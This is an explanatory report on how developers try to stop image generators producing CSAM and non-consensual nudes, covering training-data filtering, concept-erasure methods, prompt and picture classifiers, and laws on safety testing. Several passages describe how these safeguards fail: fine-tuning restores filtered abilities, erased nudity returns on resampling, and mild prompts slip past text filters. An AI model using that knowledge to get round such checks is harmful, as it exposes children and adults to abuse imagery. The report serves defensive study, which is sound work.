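Filtering did make the children in the pictures look older. Raters put their average age at about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. The filtered models seem to have drawn on what they had learned about young adults. A picture of a 15-year-old in sexually explicit conduct is still CSAM, so the shift doesn't make the output lawful. It may make a model less useful to some abusers, and Creţu and colleagues argue that this is a more realistic aim than preventing every picture that anyone might call CSAM.

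Fine-tuning the filtered models on pictures of children removed most of the protection. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The age gap shrank to about three years.

Filtering also failed to protect specific children. The researchers taught filtered and unfiltered models the likenesses of three child actors. Five members of their own team rated the resulting images, because the researchers thought it wrong to show identifiable children to outside raters. The filtered and unfiltered models did not differ significantly in how confident raters were of seeing a child wearing glasses or in how recognizable the child was. The test was small, but it concerns abuse that starts from photographs of a child the abuser knows.

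Better detection would not solve this. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that could not have been in the training data because it appeared after the model did. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 out of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses.

They conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. The claim about open-weight models is well supported, at least for anyone willing to fine-tune a model. The claim about closed-weight models depends more on how well the stand-in, a clothed child in glasses, represents CSAM. CSAM is more complicated, so a filtered model might be less able to produce it. The test models were also trained on plenty of pictures of glasses. A company that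 filters out explicit images as well as children would leave its model with few examples of either, and this experiment doesn't measure how much protection that adds. Nor does it measure the effect of combining filtering with the checks on prompts and finished pictures that a closed service can run.

### Playgrounds and mothers

A filter that removes pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked each model for 50 pictures of a "playground", a "mother" and a "woman", and had people rate them.

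The model trained on filtered LAION-Face had more trouble drawing playgrounds. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most of the faces in playground pictures are children's. The model trained on filtered CC3M didn't have this trouble, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures show no people and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

Mothers became, if anything, easier to generate, perhaps because the remaining pictures were simpler, but the generated mothers looked older. The LAION-Face model also drew mothers and women more often in the style of a painting. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings but didn't measure this.

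For each collection, the researchers tried to fix these problems with a filter that raised fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more like paintings. On CC3M, the filter created new problems, with fewer recognizable playgrounds and more stylized mothers. Some of the damage evidently comes from removing children at all, since even a perfectly accurate filter would remove a photo of a mother with her toddler.

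A standard measure of overall picture quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could miss these effects. Larger training sets would probably make playgrounds easy to draw again, but they would not restore the balance between mothers with small children and mothers without.

### Removing children, sexual content or people

A developer who wants to prevent the combination has three options, and each takes something different from ordinary users:

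| Removed from training | What ordinary users lose | Effect on sexual images of real adults |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Family scenes, school books, birthday cards, leaflets on childhood illness | None |
| Sexual content | Lawful adult sexual images and, if the filter is broad, artistic and medical nudes | Makes fabricated nudes harder, but leaves faces |
| People | Every picture with a person in it | Prevents them, unless someone modifies or combines models |

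Removing images of people from the training data worked for GLIDE, at least against prompting. Creţu and colleagues consider this too drastic because the resulting model is far less general than any on the market.

They chose to remove children because "child" is a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct". The people who labelled the 10,000 CC3M pictures disagreed about only 63, which supports this for photographs and artworks from the web, while NSFW classifiers give conflicting results on large numbers of pictures. Removing children burdens parents, teachers and illustrators, who have done nothing wrong. It also removes many pictures of adults that are mistakenly flagged as showing children.

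For a general-purpose service, removing sexual content seems to be the better option. Such a service usually forbids sexual pictures anyway, so its users lose little, and they can still generate ordinary pictures of children. But this option isn't reliable either, since the fully filtered model of Friedrich and colleagues could still generate nudity. Nobody has compared the two options on the same stand-in, so it is unknown which works better.

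A developer who wants to offer lawful adult content can't remove sexual content from the training data, so following the Thorn recommendation means removing images of children. That may be a reasonable limitation for a specialized model, whose users have little need to generate everyday scenes that include children, such as playgrounds.

### How the law limits testing

The stand-in was necessary because the law forbids the direct test. A developer who prompts a model for CSAM to check a safeguard creates CSAM if the safeguard fails.

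Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who describes testers in the United States as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while abusers face no such restraint. Some states, including Arkansas, have exempted this kind of testing from their possession laws, but those exemptions don't protect testers from federal law. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution for such tests.

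Leaving a model untested is also risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for providing a model that others use to make CSAM.

Britain has begun to change its rules. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing what their models could produce or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did, so they could not tell when a safeguard had failed. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the government create a defence for people it authorizes to test technology. The defence can cover offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images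 of adults made or shared without consent. The government may attach conditions to an authorization, make breaching them a crime and charge fees.

The section protects a tester only after the government has made regulations that set out the defence and then authorized that tester. Until then, a company that runs such a test takes the same risk as before.

The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating sexual abuse images of children, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. This offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it targets people who optimize models for abuse, not AI developers whose models others misuse. Authorized testers could use the new defence against this charge too, which would let them examine the optimized models that offenders trade.

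A British legal defence does not apply in other countries, so Creţu and colleagues, who work at institutions in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, would still need their stand-in there.

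## Removing nudity from a trained model

Filtering works only before training, so a developer who finds that a finished model draws nudity too readily would have to filter the data again and retrain. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, that would take 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Concept erasure takes less computation. It changes a trained model, or steers it as it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept such as nudity. Many methods take a few minutes on one processor, and some involve no training.

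### Steering away from nudity during generation

The simplest method is a negative prompt, which pushes the whole picture away from the listed terms. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, proposed a more selective push. At each step their program asks the network for three predictions: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt, and one with a description of unwanted content. Their default description lists 20 terms, including nudity, violence and theft. The program combines the predictions like this:

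$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma_t\bigr]$$

Without $\gamma_t$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The extra term is:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr] + s_m \nu_t$$

The program works out $\mu$ separately for every number in the latent:

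$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\bigl(1,\; s_S\,\lvert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)\rvert\bigr) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

- $c$ is the user's prompt and $c_S$ the description of unwanted content. The bracket in $\gamma_t$ is the direction in which that description would pull the picture.
- $\mu$ sets how much of that pull to subtract, from none (0) to all of it (1).
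- $\lambda$ is a threshold. Raising it makes the correction apply to more of the picture.
- $s_S$ is the strength of the correction. In the medium setting it is 1,000, so $\mu$ quickly reaches its limit of 1.
- $\nu_t$ is a running average of earlier corrections, and $s_m$ is its weight. It strengthens a correction that keeps pointing the same way.

Schramowski and colleagues print "max" in the formula for $\mu$, but they describe a cap at 1, which requires "min".

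In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.50 for one number without a prompt and 0.55 with the user's prompt, so ordinary guidance at a scale of 12 gives 1.10. If the prediction with the unwanted description is 0.60, subtracting it from the prediction with the user's prompt gives −0.05. This is below the medium setting's threshold of 0.01, so $\mu$ is 1 and, leaving out the running average, $\gamma_t$ is 0.10. The combined prediction becomes 0.50 + 12 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.10. If the unwanted description gives 0.45, the difference is 0.10, which is above the threshold, so $\mu$ is 0 and the prediction stays at 1.10.

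The medium setting also leaves the correction off for the first 10 steps of a typical run of about 50. The picture's layout forms during those steps, so the correction mostly changes details. The method needs no training, and a developer can change the list of unwanted terms at any time. But it is part of the program that runs the model and doesn't change the weights, so it gives little protection once the weights are openly released.

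### Training a model to steer itself

Gandikota and colleagues moved the steering into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no outside pictures:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Have the model in training generate a partly finished picture from the prompt "nudity".
3. Ask the frozen copy to predict the noise in that picture twice, with the prompt and without it.
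4. Adjust the model in training so that its own prediction for "nudity" moves toward a target on the opposite side.

The target is:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights in training and $\theta^*$ for the frozen originals.
- $c$ is the concept to erase.
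- $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure.
- The arrow means that training pulls the left side toward the right side.

If the frozen copy predicts 0.50 without a prompt and 0.55 with the prompt "nudity", the target is 0.45 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.35 at $\eta = 3$. After training, the word "nudity" pushes the picture away from nudity.

The rule comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want each picture $x$ to become less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the concept:

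$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

If two pictures were equally likely before, and one has a 0.8 probability of counting as nudity and the other 0.1, then at $\eta = 1$ the second becomes eight times as likely as the first. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with a ratio of $P(x \mid c)$ to $P(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. A diffusion model's noise predictions describe how these log-probabilities change as the picture changes, so the training target can be computed from them.

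The result also depends on which weights are trained. One variant, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It suits removing an artist's style that appears when someone types the artist's name. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues preferred ESD-u, which trains the other layers, because many prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it.

Stronger erasure did more damage. Gandikota and colleagues had models with "nudity" erased draw ordinary objects, such as churches and golf balls, and checked whether an image classifier still recognized them:

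| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Drop in recognition of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

### Editing selected weights

Other methods change a smaller part of the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe several of them and timed each on one processor:

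| Method | What it changes | Example pictures it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Layers other than cross-attention | None | 6 min 37 s |
| UCE | Layers that pass the prompt to the denoising network | None | 2 min 11 s |
| MACE | Cross-attention layers | Unsafe ones | 1 min 3 s |
| SalUn | The weights most sensitive to the concept | Safe and unsafe ones | 8 min 10 s |

UCE (unified concept editing) gives one concept the effect of another, so that "nudity" might act like an empty prompt. It calculates the new weights with a formula instead of training them gradually. MACE (mass concept erasure) uses masks to locate the concept within example pictures, then trains the cross-attention layers to suppress it in those areas. SalUn (saliency unlearning) uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that respond most to the concept, then retrains those weights to connect the concept with safe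 pictures.

In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) also trained Stable Diffusion to replace nudity with other content, so that words such as "naked" produced the kind of picture it had previously made for "a person wearing clothes". They penalized changes to weights that mattered for everything else.

### The early test: I2P and NudeNet

Schramowski and colleagues also built I2P, a set of test prompts. They had found that Stable Diffusion often drew nudity unprompted. The prompt "japanese body" produced explicit nudes more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. Researchers came to test erasure usually by generating one picture for each I2P prompt and running NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, on the results.

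On this test, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 pictures with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and 134 from version 1.4 after ESD. Compared with the original version 1.4, the count was about 48% lower for the filtered model and 83% lower after ESD, which took a few minutes.

The test is now mainly of historical interest. Most I2P prompts don't lead to nudity. Annotators working for Chen and colleagues found it in only 15.5% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. *Haste Makes Waste?* relied mainly on a more explicit set of prompts for this reason. NudeNet also reports exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a count of "exposed body parts" can include the feet of someone in sandals. Heng and Soh acknowledged some false positives at the threshold they used.

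The choice of detector can change the result considerably. Chen and colleagues used an AI model that answers questions about a picture, and found that version 2.1 produced only 12% fewer nude pictures than version 1.4 on I2P. Gandikota and colleagues counted with NudeNet and found a drop of nearly half for version 2.0. Part of the gap may come from version 2.1's looser filter and from counting different things, but a developer choosing between filtering and erasure would reach very different conclusions from the two figures.

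### What erasure does to ordinary pictures

Chen and colleagues put 13 erasure methods through the same tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They asked each to remove nudity, violence and horror together, using 14 terms or 600 example pictures. To measure the damage, they generated pictures from 10,000 everyday captions and computed FID, for which lower is better:

| Method | Reduction in unwanted pictures | FID on everyday captions |
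|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80.2% | 27.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 91.8% | 33.4 |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 17.8 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 51.2 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 24.7 |

Each increase in the strength of Safe Latent Diffusion removed more unwanted pictures but made ordinary ones worse. ESD-u had the best FID but removed hardly anything. But when Chen and colleagues used it to erase only "nudity", it reduced nude pictures on I2P by 72%. They attribute its uneven results to settings that suit one concept and fail on others.

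MACE's poor score also seems to depend on the long list of targets. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 18.8 for MACE when it erases only nudity, close to the original model's 17.8.

Because FID can miss damage to bodies, Chen and colleagues also measured whether each method removed intimate body parts or exposed skin in general. For each group of body parts, they calculated the share of NudeNet detections that erasure had eliminated:

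$$E = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

Their Genital Ratio Difference is the gap between two such shares:

$$\text{GRD} = E_{\text{genital}} - E_{\text{other}}$$

The "genital" group also includes breasts and buttocks, and the other group includes feet, armpits and bellies. If a method removes 90% of the detections in the genital group and 78% in the other, its GRD is 12 percentage points. A higher GRD means the method is more precise.

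Safe Latent Diffusion scored highest, at 12.0, on its medium setting, but only 3.8 at maximum strength. ESD-x scored 10.3, MACE 3.5 and UCE 3.4. ESD-u scored −0.3, so it suppressed feet and bellies about as thoroughly as breasts and genitals. SalUn scored lowest, at −6.4.

A model can score low and still draw bodies well. Putting a T-shirt on a nude hides the belly as well as the breasts, and that is a good result. SalUn's negative score is harder to excuse, because the method removed a larger share of feet, armpits and bellies than of the parts it was supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues explain that SalUn learns what nudity is from unsafe pictures, and that the model comes to associate the entire human body with nudity. This would make the model worse at drawing swimmers, dancers and people at the beach.

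Komaei Koma and colleagues found damage of this kind with a different measure. They made prompts about nudity harmless, for example by changing "a nude person" to "a person", and scored how well the pictures matched the new text. The original model scored 0.247, MACE 0.244, ESD 0.221 and SalUn 0.200. SalUn also left the least nudity of the methods they compared, so part of its gain in safety came with worse results on ordinary requests for people.

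These results make it more plausible that safety training contributed to the deformed bodies that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated, but they don't show that it did, because Stability AI never explained which technique it used.

Even a precise method removes more than pornography, because its target is usually the word "nudity" or something close to it, which also covers life drawing and medical illustration. Like data filtering, erasing nudity leaves the model able to draw a particular person's face. For a celebrity, a developer can erase the name separately, as Heng and Soh did with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. This doesn't protect a private person whose name the model hasn't learned and whose face comes from a user's own photographs. Counts of nudity therefore can't show how well erasure protects against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

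### Pictures with nobody left in them

A nudity detector will pass a picture of a clothed woman, but it may also pass a smear of colour, so erasure that ruins the picture can count as a success. Heng and Soh saw signs of this problem in 2023. For prompts that named Brad Pitt, 10% of the original model's pictures had no detectable face. After ESD-x was used to erase him from the model, the share rose to 35%.

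Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use an AI model that can read images to label each picture as safe, partly in violation, fully in violation, or "not relevant". In a nudity test, "not relevant" means that no recognizable person remains, which lets them count these failures separately. The labeling model agreed with human judgments on 93% of 43 pictures in the sexual category.

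RECE, another method that edits weights by formula, looks worse when the extra label is counted. On 79 prompts likely to produce nudity, it produced no full violations, but 45.6% of its pictures had no recognizable person, compared with 3.8% for the unmodified model. With Safe Latent Diffusion at maximum strength, 11.4% of pictures had no recognizable person and 31.6% were still full violations.

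Kil and colleagues propose a method that changes less of the picture. Once the network's predictions start to lean toward a sexual concept, the method locates the regions involved and pushes only those away from "naked body" and toward a safe counterpart such as "clothed person". On the same 79 prompts, 2.5% of the pictures were full violations and 1.3% had no recognizable person. The researchers designed both the method and the scoring, so a comparison by another team would be useful. Even so, a test of erasure should check that the person is still there.

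### Fast models are harder to change

Most of these methods grew up around Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Many newer systems come in fast versions that make a picture in one to four steps. Developers produce them by distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to reproduce the results of a slower "teacher". *Haste Makes Waste?* compares students and teachers on 1,000 explicit prompts, using NudeNet to find the share of pictures with explicit nudity:

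| Model | Steps | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 27.8% |

The students produced more nudity than their teachers, both before erasure and after every kind of erasure. EraseAnything, a method developed for recent flow-matching models, barely affected Turbo. The absolute levels again depend on the detector. After ESD, the safety checker from early versions of Stable Diffusion flagged 38.9% of the pictures from Large, while NudeNet flagged 8.2%. The students did worse than their teachers according to both detectors.

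Speed and erasure don't seem to be inherently at odds. When the researchers compared the weight changes that each kind of training called for, the two were almost unrelated. They found two likelier causes:

- **Sensitivity.** A small random change to the weights altered Turbo's predictions about 2.3 times as much as Large's, so an edit can easily have effects that nobody intended.
- **Built-in guidance.** Students such as Turbo learn to imitate predictions that already include classifier-free guidance. This distorts the difference between the predictions with and without "nudity", on which ESD relies.

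The researchers then adapted ESD to fast models. Their version, DICE, trains on noisy pictures like those used in distillation and keeps harmless output close to the student's rather than the teacher's. On FLUX Schnell, another four-step model, DICE reduced the rate of nudity to 4.6%, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method they tested.

### Erasure in video models

Video adds the difficulty that a body has to stay clothed from frame to frame. Xie and colleagues, who found that nudity separates from unrelated content only at certain depths of the text encoder, turned that finding into an erasure method called CLEAR. It has three stages:

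1. Compare pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the concept.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the encoder's dense signals into many simpler features, to find features specific to the concept, and choose the layer where they stand out best.
3. Subtract those features at that layer whenever the model runs, leaving the video model's own weights unchanged.

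On the video model Wan2.2-5B, the share of frames with nudity fell from 67.3% to 11.1%. The frames scored as well as before for image quality. But the match between the video and its prompt fell from 0.231 to 0.175, and pushing harder made it much worse:

| Method and strength | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| CLEAR, strength 8 | 28.4% | 0.194 |
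| CLEAR, strength 10 | 11.1% | 0.175 |
| CLEAR, strength 12 | 3.2% | 0.093 |
| T2VUnlearning, which retrains the weights | 18.6% | 0.217 |

Some loss is unavoidable, because a video that leaves out the requested nudity matches its prompt less well. But T2VUnlearning also removed most of the nudity and kept nearly all of the match, so the missing nudity can't explain all of the loss. Xie and colleagues describe nudity as deeply entangled with human structure, and at strength 12 the model seems to lose much of the rest of the scene along with it. CLEAR removes more nudity than T2VUnlearning, but I would not assume it is the better choice for a service whose users mostly want ordinary videos of people.

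### Whether erasure lasts

Researchers have found that erased concepts can often be recovered, and that suppressed concepts can also return after fine-tuning. This contradicts the 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that ESD removes concepts permanently, so that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their claim was reasonable as a contrast with run-time steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

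Nudity sometimes reappears even when nobody tries to defeat the removal. Komaei Koma and colleagues generated one picture for each of 200 prompts about nudity, from a fixed starting noise. They discarded the prompts that produced nudity and ran the rest again from 20 other random starting noises, as happens when a user asks for another picture. Nudity appeared in 1% of the new pictures with SalUn, 7% with ESD, 22% with MACE, 25% with UCE and 55% with an older method, Forget-Me-Not.

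A test with one picture per prompt still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate. ESD failed on 14% of pictures in the single-noise test and on 12.75% of the 4,000 pictures made from 20 noises per prompt. But as with filtered models, one safe picture doesn't show that a prompt is safe. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, NudeNet flagged 8.2% of single pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large after ESD, yet 26.5% of prompts produced at least one flagged picture in five attempts.

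Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to the random starting noises that erasure methods train on. Many of these wouldn't lead to nudity anyway, so much of a short training run teaches the model little. The researchers instead draw 20 noises at a time, use a classifier to score the resulting pictures for nudity, and train only on the four that score highest. This cut the rate at which nudity returned from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 4% to 0.5% for a newer method, ACE. It also reduced failures on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Dev.

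## Checking prompts and pictures when the model is used

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse a request before the model draws anything, and it can examine the finished picture before the user sees it. It therefore doesn't have to make the model incapable of drawing nudity.

### One request through DALL·E 3

OpenAI described a system of this kind for DALL·E 3 in 2023. Users talked to ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts for the image model. Suppose a user asks for a famous actor sunbathing by a pool, holding a can of a well-known soft drink. OpenAI lists five safeguards that the request could meet:

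1. ChatGPT may decline to write a prompt for it.
2. A text classifier checks the user's messages, and the service refuses if they seem to violate the usage policy.
3. Blocklists catch particular words and names.
4. ChatGPT rewrites the request. It removes the actor's name, makes the can generic and adds details about the person and the scene.
5. An image classifier scores the finished picture, and the service may withhold it.

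If the request passes every check, the user gets a picture of an unknown sunbather with an unbranded can.

Rewriting prompts can spoil ordinary requests. Early versions changed details that users had specified, added people to scenes and gave human features to things that weren't human.

Removing names did not keep public figures out of the images either. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, some of whom users had not named. OpenAI extended its blocklist and added a classifier that detects public figures in finished images. These measures make it harder to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of public figures, but not of private people.

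### Why words are a poor guide to pictures

The first three safeguards check only the prompt. OpenAI's testers found that harmless prompts could produce pictures the company wanted to block. OpenAI saw this as a reason to check the pictures too.

Chen and colleagues measured how loose the connection is. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from four sets of prompts and had three experts label each picture for nudity, violence and horror. They also scored the prompts with Perspective, a program that rates how offensive a text is from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.5 and above as highly toxic:

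| Prompt set | Highly toxic prompts | Pictures with nudity | Pictures with nudity, violence or horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, from an internet forum | 100% | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Lexica, from a gallery of AI-generated pictures | 1.2% | 13.8% | 54.4% |
| I2P | 1.5% | 15.5% | 41.0% |
| Template, built from explicit phrases | 10.5% | 27.3% | 75.8% |

Many of the 4chan prompts are insults or opinions that describe nothing a model could draw. The mostly mild Lexica prompts produced more than twice as many unwanted pictures, but the difference comes from horror and violence. They produced nudity nearly as often as the 4chan prompts. A filter that rejected every highly toxic prompt would therefore block the whole 4chan set, although 85% of its pictures contained no nudity, and allow almost all of the Lexica set.

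Chen and colleagues conclude that word filters and blocklists are inadequate. Their data are weaker evidence about prompt checks in general, because Perspective measures offensiveness, and a polite request for a nude isn't offensive. A classifier trained to recognize requests for sexual pictures should do better.

### How a picture classifier decides

A picture classifier usually has two parts. An image encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and a much smaller part turns those numbers into a score. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, describe several classifiers of this type. The safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion works from a list of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude". Other developers train the scoring part on labelled pictures. In its simplest form, it adds up the encoder's numbers with different weights and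 squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f(x)+b)}}$$

- $f(x)$ is the encoder's list of numbers for the picture $x$.
- $w$ is the list of weights that training has found for them, and $b$ is a constant.
- $s(x)$ is the score. The service blocks the picture if the score reaches a threshold that the developer chooses.

If the weighted total $w\cdot f(x)+b$ is 2, the score is 0.88. A service with a threshold of 0.8 would block the picture, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would show it.

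For DALL·E 3, OpenAI left the CLIP encoder unchanged and trained a small scoring model on top of it. OpenAI first labeled the training pictures by running their prompts through a text classifier and assuming that unsafe prompts gave unsafe pictures. Many didn't, so the scoring model learned from wrong labels.

OpenAI then used a Microsoft service that scores how "racy" a picture is. The service's own yes-or-no labels were unreliable, so people checked 1,024 pictures from across the range of scores to find a better threshold, which OpenAI used to relabel the rest.

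Pictures with only a small sexual area were another problem. OpenAI built training examples of these by replacing a fifth of a harmless picture with a racy one. A classifier could have learned to react to any pasted patch, so OpenAI also made copies with a harmless picture pasted into the same place.

Before the last change, the classifier examined only a central square, which covers half of a picture that is twice as wide as it is high. In the final version, the program scores three overlapping sections and uses the highest score.

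The table shows the effect as OpenAI added each change to the ones before it:

| Change | Racy pictures caught, general test | False alarms, general test | Racy pictures caught, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned | 87.4% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 48.4% |
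| Pasted patches | 88.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% |
| Three sections | 88.1% | 10.4% | 78.1% |

Better labels accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms. The hard test has 64 pictures, many with small offensive areas, and the number caught rose from one to 50. With so few pictures, the final rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Some of this progress does not show up in OpenAI's summary measure, the chance that a randomly chosen racy picture scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the general test, the pasted patches changed this measure from 95.7% to 95.6%, while detection on the hard test rose by 16 points.

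### Classifiers and generated pictures

Many of the safety classifiers used with image generators were trained on photographs. Qu and colleagues tested how well such classifiers work on generated images. They searched LAION-5B and Lexica for 158 unsafe keywords and labelled the results themselves. The resulting set had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe pictures, some real and some generated. They used it to test five conventional classifiers and three AI models that can answer questions about images.

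Classifiers trained only on real pictures did worse on generated ones. Generated pictures tend to be noisier and more complex. They also often show sexual or violent content in a painted style or arrange several pictures in a grid, and both features disrupted the classifiers. GPT-4V, one of the general-purpose models, performed best overall.

Sexual content was among the easier categories, with an average F1 score of nearly 0.8. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

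$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A classifier that catches 80% of sexual pictures, and is right about 80% of the pictures it flags, scores 0.8. One that catches 93% and is right about 70% of those it flags gets the same score, though it would annoy ordinary users more. The three people who labelled the pictures agreed with one another only moderately, so no classifier could have agreed with all of them.

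NudeNet was one of the classifiers that did worse on generated pictures, so studies of concept erasure that rely on it may contain more errors than its record on photographs suggests, especially for pictures in an artistic style.

### What OpenAI reports about its newer models

OpenAI now uses what it calls a safety reasoning model to check pictures. A conventional classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so changing a category requires new labels and retraining. A reasoning model can apply a written policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a public model of this kind for text, which takes the developer's policy as input each time it runs and outputs its reasoning. In principle, a developer could allow breastfeeding pictures by adding a sentence to the policy.

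OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate detection rates for the prompt check and the picture check. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, let the model draw them, and had an AI grader judge each result ten times. It then measured how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. In the "thinking" mode, the model reasons about a request before drawing:

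| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The picture check did better than the prompt check in both modes, as one would expect if prompts predict pictures poorly. But in standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 forbidden pictures that the picture check missed.

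If the two checks failed independently, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the forbidden pictures in standard mode, or about 20. Both actually missed 27, so their failures overlap somewhat more than chance would predict, but not enough to make a second check pointless.

In both modes, a little under 1% of all pictures were forbidden ones that passed both checks. Detection rates were lower in thinking mode, but that mode also produced far fewer forbidden pictures to detect, because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture.

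For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026 in two versions called Sunburst and Flare, OpenAI breaks the results down by category. These are the outcomes for prompts designed to produce sexual pictures:

| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

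The checks matter much more for sexual requests than for other requests. Across all categories, Sunburst produced a harmless picture for 77.0% of the prompts, and the service had to block only 21.9%. For sexual prompts, these proportions are roughly reversed.

The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst may be due to chance. The percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts in which Images 2.0 failed four times and Sunburst once, and OpenAI notes that no difference in how often forbidden pictures were shown was statistically significant. OpenAI also gives no separate rate for NCII, because it counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a mixed category that includes religious satire.

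At a failure rate of 0.52%, someone drawing prompts at random from such a test would need about 575 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. With the models that Creţu and colleagues trained without most pictures of children, it took about a dozen attempts to produce the harmless stand-in. The comparison is rough, but a company that hosts its model can also notice a user who makes hundreds of forbidden requests.

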